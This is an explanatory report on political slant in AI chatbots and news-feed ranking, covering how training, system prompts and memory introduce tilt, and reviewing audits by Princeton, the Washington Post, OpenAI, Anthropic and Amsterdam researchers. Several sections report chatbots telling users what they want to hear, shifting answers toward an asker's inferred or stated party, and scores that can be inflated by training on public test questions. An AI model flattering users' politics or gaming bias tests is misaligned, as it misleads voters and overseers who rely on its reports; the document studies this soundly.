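# Political bias in AI assistants and news feeds: what partisans perceive, whom they trust, and what happens when system prompts become public

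## How political slant enters a chatbot or a news feed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to predict text. A feed algorithm selects and orders the posts a person sees on a social media platform such as X or Facebook. Chatbots and feeds now carry a good deal of political information, and some politicians and users in the United States accuse both of partisanship.

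Arguments about political slant are much older than chatbots and news feeds. *AI's Political Architecture*, a late-2025 essay on how Americans see bias in LLMs, traces them back through the press. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a connection to a party. From 1949 until the regulator repealed it in 1987, a federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. But a newspaper or broadcaster put out one product that anyone could inspect. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user and a feed algorithm assembles a different page for each, so hardly anyone outside the company can see the output as a whole.

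Political slant is a systematic tilt of content towards one party or ideology, and any claim about it depends on the method of scoring. Whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, for example, has no correct answer to measure a deviation from, so researchers can only compare answers with one another or ask people how they perceive them. Perceived slant is the tilt readers report, regardless of what an automated test finds. Value-laden tuning is any choice in training or instructions that determines how a system handles contested values, including the choice to stay neutral. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that this was for each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but someone still has to decide which questions a chatbot should treat as having two sides.

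### From a question to an answer

If a voter in Texas tells ChatGPT that the cost of living matters most and asks whom to support for the Senate, much of what shapes the answer happened long before the voter typed anything.

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns which arguments tend to accompany words like "tariffs" or "immigration" in that text. If one side of a dispute has written more of it, the model will more readily produce that side's framing. Filtering can also add slant, because developers remove material they judge hateful or unreliable, and people disagree politically about what belongs in those categories. Outsiders can rarely check any of this because most large companies keep their training data private, and even the companies' own staff can read only a small fraction of it.

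After this first stage, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by using human or automated feedback to shape its responses. In a common version, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If the raters tend to prefer answers about the economy that open with wages over answers that open with taxes, the model will learn to open with wages, even though nobody has written a political rule. The developer can inspect the raters' guidelines and their ratings. The public sees the guidelines if the company publishes them, but almost never sees the ratings.

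Slant can also enter through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. The model processes these instructions together with the user's question. A system prompt may set the tone, give today's date, list the available tools, or tell the model not to name a preferred candidate. The operator may not be the company that trained the model, since a business that builds a product on someone else's LLM writes its own system prompt. Unlike a change to post-training, a change to the system prompt requires only a text edit, which can reach every user within minutes. This probably makes it the easiest place to introduce a tilt, as several incidents with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, later showed. It is also the easiest part to disclose, because it is written in ordinary prose.

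When a user asks about a current Senate race, the chatbot will often search the web. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model summarizes some of them. The search engine's ranking affects the answer, and so does which news outlets allow AI companies to use their pages. The answer usually links to the pages it draws on but not to those the model left out, so the user sees only part of what the search returned.

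The last ingredient is memory, which differs from user to user. ChatGPT summarises earlier conversations and uses the summary to tailor later replies, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Princeton researchers measured the political effect in the last days before the November 2026 midterms and published preliminary results in the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question four times through the participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats let the team measure how much the answers vary by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which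 setting had produced it.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) towards the participant's own party, a small shift of about a tenth of a point or less on the seven-point scale. It would also be hard to notice, because the Texas voter sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers saw no substantial difference in sources or tone. The shift seems to lie in what the answers emphasise. The experiment may also understate the full effect of personalisation, since a model can often see a user's full name and approximate location even when memory is off.

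All of this limits what an audit, a test of a deployed system from outside, can establish. Many audits send their questions through a programming interface for software developers, which is convenient but bypasses the consumer product's system prompt, its memory and some of its tools. Testing the consumer product itself, as the Princeton team did, measures the combined effect of all these steps. An outsider can isolate the effect of memory by switching it on and off, but can't do the same for the training text or the raters' preferences.

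### From a post to a screen

A feed algorithm mostly works with posts that other people have written, so its influence comes from choosing and ordering them. *AI’s Political Architecture* describes AI companies as closer to authors and social media platforms as closer to curators, though curation can still slant a feed considerably. Feed designs vary by platform, but they usually share a few stages.

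The software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts that similar users have engaged with. For each candidate it then predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it or linger on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

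The weights can reverse the order in which two posts rank. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both carry a weight of 1, post A scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply carries a weight of 10, post B scores higher, 0.34 to 0.20. Neither formula includes political party, but if politicians on one side write posts that provoke more replies, the second formula will move that side's posts up the feed. The engineers who chose the weight may never have thought about politics.

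After scoring, the platform applies its content rules, removing some posts and demoting others. In the United States, many on the left argue that the algorithms and the structure of the networks favour right-wing content, while many on the right argue that the content policies favour the left and censor conservatives. Both could be right about the same platform, because different stages can tilt in opposite directions.

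Users' own reactions then affect what they see later. Someone who sees a post from an unfamiliar commentator may follow that account, and its posts will then appear even in a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Switching the ranking off therefore doesn't return users to the feed they started with. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline for researchers, but it is hardly neutral because it reflects whom people follow and which of those accounts post most often. Users get no list of the posts that were left out, and they can't see the scores and weights used in the ranking unless the company publishes them.

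### Tilt, perceived tilt and trust

Public argument about political slant tends to merge three questions: whether the content tilts, whether readers see a tilt, and whether they trust the source. The answers can differ. The memory effect in ChatGPT is a measurable tilt that a reader would probably miss. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when LLMs grade political answers for slant, their grades frequently differ from what Americans perceive in the same text. Trust may not match either the measured or the perceived tilt. A Republican might judge an answer fair and still distrust the company behind it, and a Democrat might notice a lean towards the Democrats and think better of the chatbot for it. A company that publishes a low slant score from its own automated test has therefore addressed only the first question.

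In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same American network news coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre, in which a Lebanese militia allied with Israel killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students judged the coverage biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students judged it biased in Israel's favour. Students without a strong allegiance fell in between. Psychologists now use the term "hostile media effect" for partisans' tendency to see such coverage as biased against their own side.

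Vallone, Ross and Lepper proposed two mechanisms. The first is that partisans disagreed about the facts, and so about what fair coverage would look like. Someone convinced that one side is plainly in the right will see a report that treats both sides evenly as distorted. The second is that the two groups noticed and remembered different things, and each recalled more negative than positive references to its own side. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its cause. Within both groups, students who knew more about the conflict perceived more bias.

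If Democrats and Republicans start from different ideas of a fair answer on immigration, a chatbot can't give one answer that matches both, and an answer midway between them may disappoint everyone. Complaints from both sides are also poor evidence that a chatbot is neutral, because committed partisans might well complain even about an answer that leans moderately toward one side.

The hostile media effect may be weaker with chatbots, however. The students had strong feelings about a particular war and were judging broadcasts that millions of others would also see. A chatbot's answers are private, and its memory may shift them towards the user's own views. Allegiance also doesn't fully explain how people perceive slant. In the reader ratings that the essay describes, even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models, which the hostile media effect alone would not predict.

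### How many Americans ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy. The lower figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The higher figure comes from a 2026 report by the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center.

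Most of the gap probably reflects different definitions of use. Pew asked only about chatbots, one set of elections, and what people were doing at the time. Looser definitions yield larger numbers. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), from an April poll of 1,000 adults, puts the share who never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics at 56%, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. A May Gallup poll shows the same spread within a single question. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that 7% of adults rely on AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and 57% don't use it for news at all, so the share counted as users is either 7% or roughly 40%, depending on where one draws the line.

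Survey estimates also depend on which tool the question names. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 49% of adults use chatbots and 13% use them to get news, while 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. A question about "AI" could count someone who reads a search summary about a candidate but never opens a chatbot, while a question about "chatbots" would not. Polls also cover different populations and periods. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of voters expected to seek information from chatbots in the autumn, whereas *Americans and AI 2026* reports what adults already do.

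Pew's 8% is the better estimate of how many people deliberately use a chatbot to follow a particular election, while a figure near 40% makes more sense as an estimate of any contact, however rare. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the October survey, breaks down what that 8% wanted. Of these users, 76% sought candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% looked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults. The breakdown is based on only 427 respondents, so each share has a margin of error of 5.7 points.

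*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler of queries to Grok and ChatGPT, in which between 5% and 18% of queries were political. These percentages count queries, so they don't show what share of people asked about politics. Users asked for facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for, so any slant will mostly reach them through which facts the chatbot selects and emphasizes. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over.

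## Tests of what chatbots say about politics

An automated test of political slant sends a chatbot a fixed set of questions and scores the answers by a rule. Most such tests place the leading chatbots left of the American centre. How far left they score depends heavily on how the tester asks the questions and what the rule counts. Some of the most widely reported numbers come from test conditions that few users encounter.

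### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a chatbot a political quiz designed for people. In the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, respondents mark how strongly they agree or disagree with each of 62 statements. In 2023 Jochen Hartmann and colleagues gave it to ChatGPT and placed the chatbot among left-wing libertarians. Later studies of other models mostly found the same leaning.

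Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran the quiz on six models in April 2026. They gave +2 for strong agreement with a right-leaning statement, +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and −2 for strong disagreement, and reversed the signs for left-leaning statements. Every model averaged below zero. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came closest to the centre at −0.42, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were furthest left at −1.23.

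The quiz isn't balanced. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, 36 of the statements lean right, 20 lean left and 6 have no political direction. A respondent who mildly agreed with everything would get 36 points on the right and 20 on the left, for a score of (36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26, without holding any consistent view. LLMs, like people, tend somewhat to agree with whatever statement they get, so this imbalance should push their scores to the right. Their scores are on the left anyway, so the imbalance can't explain the result. It could still distort a comparison between two models if one agrees more readily than the other.

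A bigger problem is that the quiz forces the chatbot to pick a side. Asked an open question about abortion, a chatbot might set out both positions and stop there, so the score records a choice it might never make in conversation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) objects to multiple-choice tests on these grounds, arguing that they cover only a small part of everyday use. Earlier work by Paul Röttger and colleagues found that the answers shift with the wording and framing of the questions. Even a score of zero is hard to interpret, because a model could reach it by giving strongly left-wing answers to half the questions and strongly right-wing answers to the rest. The midpoint of an online quiz also needn't match the political centre of any country.

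Comparing models with real survey respondents avoids the arbitrary midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel did this with 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans between 2017 and 2021, using a method that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a question has four options from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". The researchers calculate how much of the model's answer distribution they would have to shift, and how many options along, to match Democrats' answers. They do the same for Republicans and see which distance is shorter. Each of the six models was closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the questions, where a model with no lean would be near 50%. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure rose to 75–82%. This is better evidence than the quiz, although both parties' supporters may have changed their opinions since 2021, and the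 model still has to choose from a list.

Quizzes are probably most useful for tracking change, since their flaws are the same each time. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots to see whether their answers had shifted with the change of power in Washington. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that only Grok's answers had shifted noticeably.

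### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post tried open questions instead. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen of them. The questions came from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford of how Americans perceive slant in chatbot answers. They covered topics such as the death penalty, the electoral college and *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending.

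The Post sent the questions through a programming interface. In a short system prompt, it told the model to limit each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to write in the first person or add a title. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. To check for consistency, the Post asked every question five times and used a small OpenAI model to sort the repeats. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

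According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It favoured overturning *Citizens United*, abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Gemini included both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and included both sides in 57%.

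Grok, which Musk has promoted as an "anti-woke" chatbot, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, made a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. If these results hold up, a company can't easily reverse a model's default lean by declaring different values, perhaps because its model learned from much the same text as other companies' models.

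OpenAI and Google told the Post they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect ordinary use, in which Claude has more room for context. The length limit mattered a great deal. A critic of the test repeated it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got results close to the Post's, and then removed the restrictions step by step.

| Condition | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
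|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, with fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit's effect is unsurprising, since a 30-word answer has less room for a second side. More surprisingly, the rest of the prompt, which contains no political instruction, had an even larger effect on GPT-5.5. The critic suspected that the word "essay" was responsible, since essays often argue for one side, but the follow-up experiments were too small to confirm or rule this out.

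The last row of the table addresses a different complaint, that some questions don't divide the parties. The Post asked, for example, whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The scoring treats "yes" as the right-leaning answer, yet most Republicans would reject it, so a model that gives arguments only against conquest counts as left-leaning for a view that both parties share. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This filter seems reasonable, though a different threshold would change the numbers somewhat. The conquest question also casts doubt on whether Gemini's balance is always a virtue, because Gemini offered arguments for both sides.

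Some other questions are partly factual. A model that reports the economic evidence against tariffs will look left-leaning in 2026, though many Republicans cited the same evidence ten years earlier. A scoring rule based only on which side an argument helps can't distinguish slant from accuracy on such questions.

Counting the sides an answer mentions can also miss a political leaning, because a chatbot that always mentioned both positions and then always recommended the left-wing one would get a perfect score for balance. The critic therefore had two newer models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rescore the longer answers for overall leaning. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, although only 10.5% were solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed and 15.8% centre-left. These ratings are weaker evidence than the counts because they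 depend on where the judging models place the centre.

The replication undermines the Post's 80% figure as a description of what ChatGPT users read, but the lean remains. The Post's test is perhaps best understood as showing which side a model includes when it has room for only one. This matters because some people do ask for very short answers.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

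OpenAI published its test in October 2025. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the charged liberal version on immigration, the questioner calls border enforcement racist and speaks of children dying. In the charged conservative version, the questioner says the country is under invasion and asks why the military isn't securing the border. The neutral version is a question about the border's role. A model should keep to the same facts and cover the same perspectives in all five versions, even if its tone varies.

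Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer on five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes. Suppose a user sends the charged liberal question about the border:

- If the chatbot puts the user's phrases in scare quotes and treats the view as illegitimate, that is *user invalidation*.
- If it replies that the user is right to be outraged and adds angry language of its own, that is *user escalation*.
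- If it says that it personally opposes border walls, that is *personal political expression*.
- If it describes the suffering of migrants and leaves out the arguments for enforcement, that is *asymmetric coverage*.
- If it declines to discuss the subject without a good reason, that is a *political refusal*.

A hypothetical reply that opened with shared outrage and then listed only humanitarian harms would lose marks for escalation and asymmetric coverage. The grader scores each axis, then gives the answer a final score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). As a guide, it uses sample answers written to OpenAI's own standards, though even these score above 0.

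Older models did fairly well on this scale, with worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. The bias mostly took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation.

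The final score doesn't measure which side a model favours. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could score the same as one that consistently favoured Democrats, so the score is not evidence for or against the claim that ChatGPT leans left. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an Ars Technica article from the same month, argues that much of what OpenAI calls bias looks more like sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That criticism goes a little too far, because three of the five axes concern what the chatbot says about one side or about its own views, but it fits the emphasis on charged questions.

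OpenAI also applied the grader to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how often political answers are biased. If 5% of queries are political, the low end of Jonathan Nagler's range, up to 0.2% of political answers could be biased. That would still be rare, but the estimate depends on how much tilt an answer must show before the grader counts it as biased.

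Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model treats opposite requests alike, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay arguing that the Democrats' health care policy is better, and the other for an essay arguing that the Republicans' policy is better. The pair passes if the two essays are equally thorough, even if neither is neutral, but gets a low mark for even-handedness if the model writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats and a few bullet points for the Republicans. The method also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses.

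| Model | Even-handedness, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These scores aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic tested Claude with its consumer system prompt, which by then included instructions to be politically even-handed. It tested Grok and Llama with their own system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the results, and says a system prompt can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. Some of GPT-5's gap may therefore come from the difference in prompts.

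A model can do well on paired prompts and still lean when nobody has told it which side to argue. Grok 4 scored 96% here, while the later Grok 4.3 gave more left-only than right-only answers in the Post's test. The versions differ, but both results would be possible even if they behaved identically, because writing a good essay for either party on request is a different skill from answering a plain question without favouring a party. The second skill matters more to a voter who asks "Should we raise taxes on the wealthy?", and Anthropic's headline score is weak evidence of it.

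Newer Claude models have scored at least as well. TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially, it promises* gives scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, the models current in the spring of 2026. Anthropic also reports on political bias in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany each release. It wrote in the card for Opus 4.8 that the model was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing political perspectives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, has separate sections on even-handedness and election integrity.

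The highest even-handedness score so far is 99%, which Anthropic announced on 14 October 2026 for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result. The site ran its own 36 pairs through Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and the two models passed 34 to 36 of them. That is encouraging but doesn't confirm the 99%, because 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 82% to 98%, and the site had designed its pairs differently. The site found stronger signs of unequal treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

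### Can a company grade itself?

Both tests can be criticized because the company defines fairness, writes the questions, picks the grader and publishes the result. OpenAI used one of its own models to grade its models against a standard it wrote, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude. If a model and its grader learned the same assumptions in training, the grader may not detect a slant they share.

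Anthropic's reply relies partly on data. It had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic also released its questions and grading instructions so that anyone can rerun the test. Its published ranking put two competitors ahead of Claude, which a rigged test probably wouldn't have done.

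The 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Adding more AI graders won't settle whether such an answer counts as unequal treatment, because that depends on how fairness is defined.

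Publishing the test helps more, because outsiders can then replace the parts they distrust. But once the questions are public, any developer can train a model to do well on them, and a rising score may then overstate how much the model has improved on other questions. The remaining check is to ask human readers from both parties to rate the answers, since their ratings don't always match those of the automated graders.

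### Changing who asks

All of these methods assume that a model has a political lean to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel questioned that assumption with an experiment that asked the same political questions each time and changed only what the asker said about themselves.

They first collected answers with no introduction, which gave the baseline results described above. They then took 587 questions, including the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties, and asked each in six versions. One version introduced the asker as a conservative Republican who wanted the model's view, and another as a progressive Democrat. Others mentioned a researcher at a liberal or a conservative think tank, or an academic studying AI. The two stages produced 30,990 responses from six models.

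When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, so every model was then closer to Republicans on most questions. It rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be progressive. The answers moved about eight times as far towards the conservative asker as towards the progressive one.

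The researchers' explanation is that the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants left-leaning answers. To test this, they had the models pick the option the asker was hoping to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no introduction, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. They picked the Democratic option 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative. When the researchers asked the models to describe the unidentified asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On this view, part of the left lean in standard tests comes from models adjusting their answers to suit the person who seems to be running the test.

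A more mundane interpretation is that a model could take the ambiguous sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer in the role of a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for some of the effect but argue that it can't be the main cause. They point to the expected answers, and to the fact that the models furthest left at baseline moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). They would expect a model with a settled ideology to resist.

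The correlation is weak evidence. With only six models, a value of 0.80 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A model that starts further left also has to shift further to reach a given conservative position, so the same pattern would appear if every model switched to a similar conservative role. The expected answers are better evidence, though, as the researchers note, a model's stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer.

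Making the asker sound like someone other than a researcher wasn't enough to remove the left lean. The researchers tried introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree filling in a postal survey. The student introduction made almost no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative introduction did. A single score still seems to be an incomplete description of a model, so a test should report both the answers to an unidentified asker and how far they move when the asker names a party.

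OpenAI found that charged liberal questions distort answers more than charged conservative ones. Its test measures something different from the Amsterdam one, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. OpenAI scores how far an answer departs from objectivity, while the Amsterdam researchers measure how far it moves from its starting point. If a model starts somewhat left of centre, a push to the left takes it further from balance, while a push to the right first brings it closer to the middle.

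### Testing the product people use

Few users state their party when they ask a chatbot a question, but it may still infer their politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that LLMs can infer a good deal about a person from location, hobbies and word choice. Princeton's field audit of 160 ChatGPT users tested whether this matters, using real histories instead of invented ones. The participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers never passed that on to ChatGPT, so it could infer their politics only from the account itself.

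The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Its questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the administration's record, voting advice and local election news. To allow for chance variation, the Center for Information Technology Policy first measured how much two answers to the same question differed in slant with memory off. An answer with memory on and one with memory off differed by 0.12 SD more than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

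The 0.12 SD figure measures how much memory changes the slant of answers, regardless of direction. The audit's other main figure is a 0.10 SD shift towards the user's own party, for which the statistical evidence is weaker (p < 0.05, against p < 0.001). Both figures are preliminary, and the Center for Information Technology Policy warns that they may change as it refines its methods.

These effects are far smaller than the reversals in the Amsterdam experiment. Some of the difference must come from the method, because a multiple-choice answer can flip completely while a paragraph about a Senate candidate changes only its emphasis. An explicit statement of party is also a much stronger signal than old conversations about work or cooking. The Princeton result is the better guide for people who never mention their politics, at least for ChatGPT during one American election, while the Amsterdam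 result is more relevant to people who tell a chatbot their views.

Most of the other tests in this section used a programming interface, so their conditions differed from those in the app. The Post's test of Claude, for instance, used its own 30-word prompt instead of the app's instructions from Anthropic to present balanced information on political questions. The Amsterdam researchers used no system prompt at all. Neither test included the chatbot's memory of the user, and OpenAI's evaluation excludes web search, which matters a lot for questions about current candidates. The interface results are still relevant to the public because many businesses build products on the same models and write their own instructions. But ChatGPT and Claude users can't learn from these results how slanted the app is, since the tests could overstate or understate the slant.

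Nearly all of these tests also stop after one answer. In a longer conversation, the user reveals more and the chatbot has more chances to adapt. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit designed for longer conversations, in which language models play users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and Grok.

Results also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a system prompt or update a model without telling anyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for putting the same questions to many models every day or every week and recording the answers, though it concedes that this would be expensive and complex. Announced changes come quickly too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's release date as 3 September, ten weeks after the Post published its results for GPT-5.5.

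## How Democrats and Republicans rate chatbot answers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 LLMs to 30 political questions and asked Americans which way the answers leaned. The Washington Post later took its questions from this study. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, or 18 per person.

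The topics included the death penalty, gun control, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and tariffs. The researchers avoided political quizzes because they wanted answers like those an ordinary user would see (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of those prompts to the study.

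### The paired comparison

Each reader saw two answers to the same question without the models' names, so opinions of Elon Musk, for example, couldn't affect how readers rated Grok. As Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, readers said whether one answer was more biased than the other, both were biased, or neither was. They then gave the direction of any bias. The researchers averaged these judgements into a slant score for each model, with negative scores for a slant towards the Democrats and positive scores for one towards the Republicans.

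To see how this kind of average works, suppose 10 Democrats and 10 Republicans read an answer that calls for abolishing the death penalty, and each judgement counts as −1, 0 or +1.

| Illustrative readers | Favours Democrats (−1) | No slant (0) | Favours Republicans (+1) | Slant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Democrats | 3 | 6 | 1 | (−3 + 1) / 10 = −0.2 |
| 10 Republicans | 6 | 3 | 1 | (−6 + 1) / 10 = −0.5 |
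| All 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 | (−9 + 2) / 20 = −0.35 |

Each party's score placed this answer on the left, although most of the Democrats saw no slant in it. The combined score depends on how many people from each party take part, so the parties' separate scores are more informative.

As with the political quizzes, a score near zero may hide opposite leans that cancel out. Scores may also depend on how answers are paired, since a mildly opinionated answer may look slanted next to a bland one and balanced next to a tirade. With thousands of different pairings, this probably has little effect on the ranking of the models, but it makes the zero point somewhat less reliable than it looks.

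### What each party saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw a left lean in nearly all the models' answers. The parties differed mainly on how strong it was. When the researchers grouped the models by company, Republicans saw a slant at all eight companies and Democrats at seven, and Republicans saw a larger slant. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Both parties rated the slant of Musk's xAI second strongest.

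Harrison also reports that the models from Google and DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This seems slightly inconsistent with Democrats seeing a slant at seven of eight companies. Grimmer told Fox Business that every model came out at least slightly to the left, so the count of seven may include slants too small to distinguish from zero.

OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, and readers saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with six topics slanted towards the Democrats, three towards the Republicans and 21 towards neither. If the published scores work like those in the example above, o3's score means that judgements of a Democratic slant outnumbered judgements of a Republican slant by 17 in every 100. Although o3's lean was consistent across topics,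 at least four in ten judgements must then have been something other than "favours Democrats".

Readers saw different political leanings in different chatbots' answers about the death penalty. They placed an answer from the Chinese company Alibaba's model on the left. It argued for abolition on the grounds that human life always has value, and it left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence. Readers rated an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning and one from Gemini as neutral.

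The team repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. *AI's Political Architecture*, by Hall, reports that readers again saw a noticeable left lean in all of them except Gemini. This time they rated Grok the most left-slanted, despite Musk's promise to make it neutral and some hasty changes to the chatbot that year. Its move from second place to first may not mean much, because the spring ranking pooled each company's models while the later one compared individual models.

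Republicans saw more left-wing slant in every model's answers than Democrats and independents did, as the hostile media effect predicts. But Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in most of the models' answers, which is the study's best evidence that readers were responding to something in the text.

### Telling a model to be neutral

The researchers then added a short instruction to the prompt telling the same models to take a neutral stance, and had readers judge the new answers.

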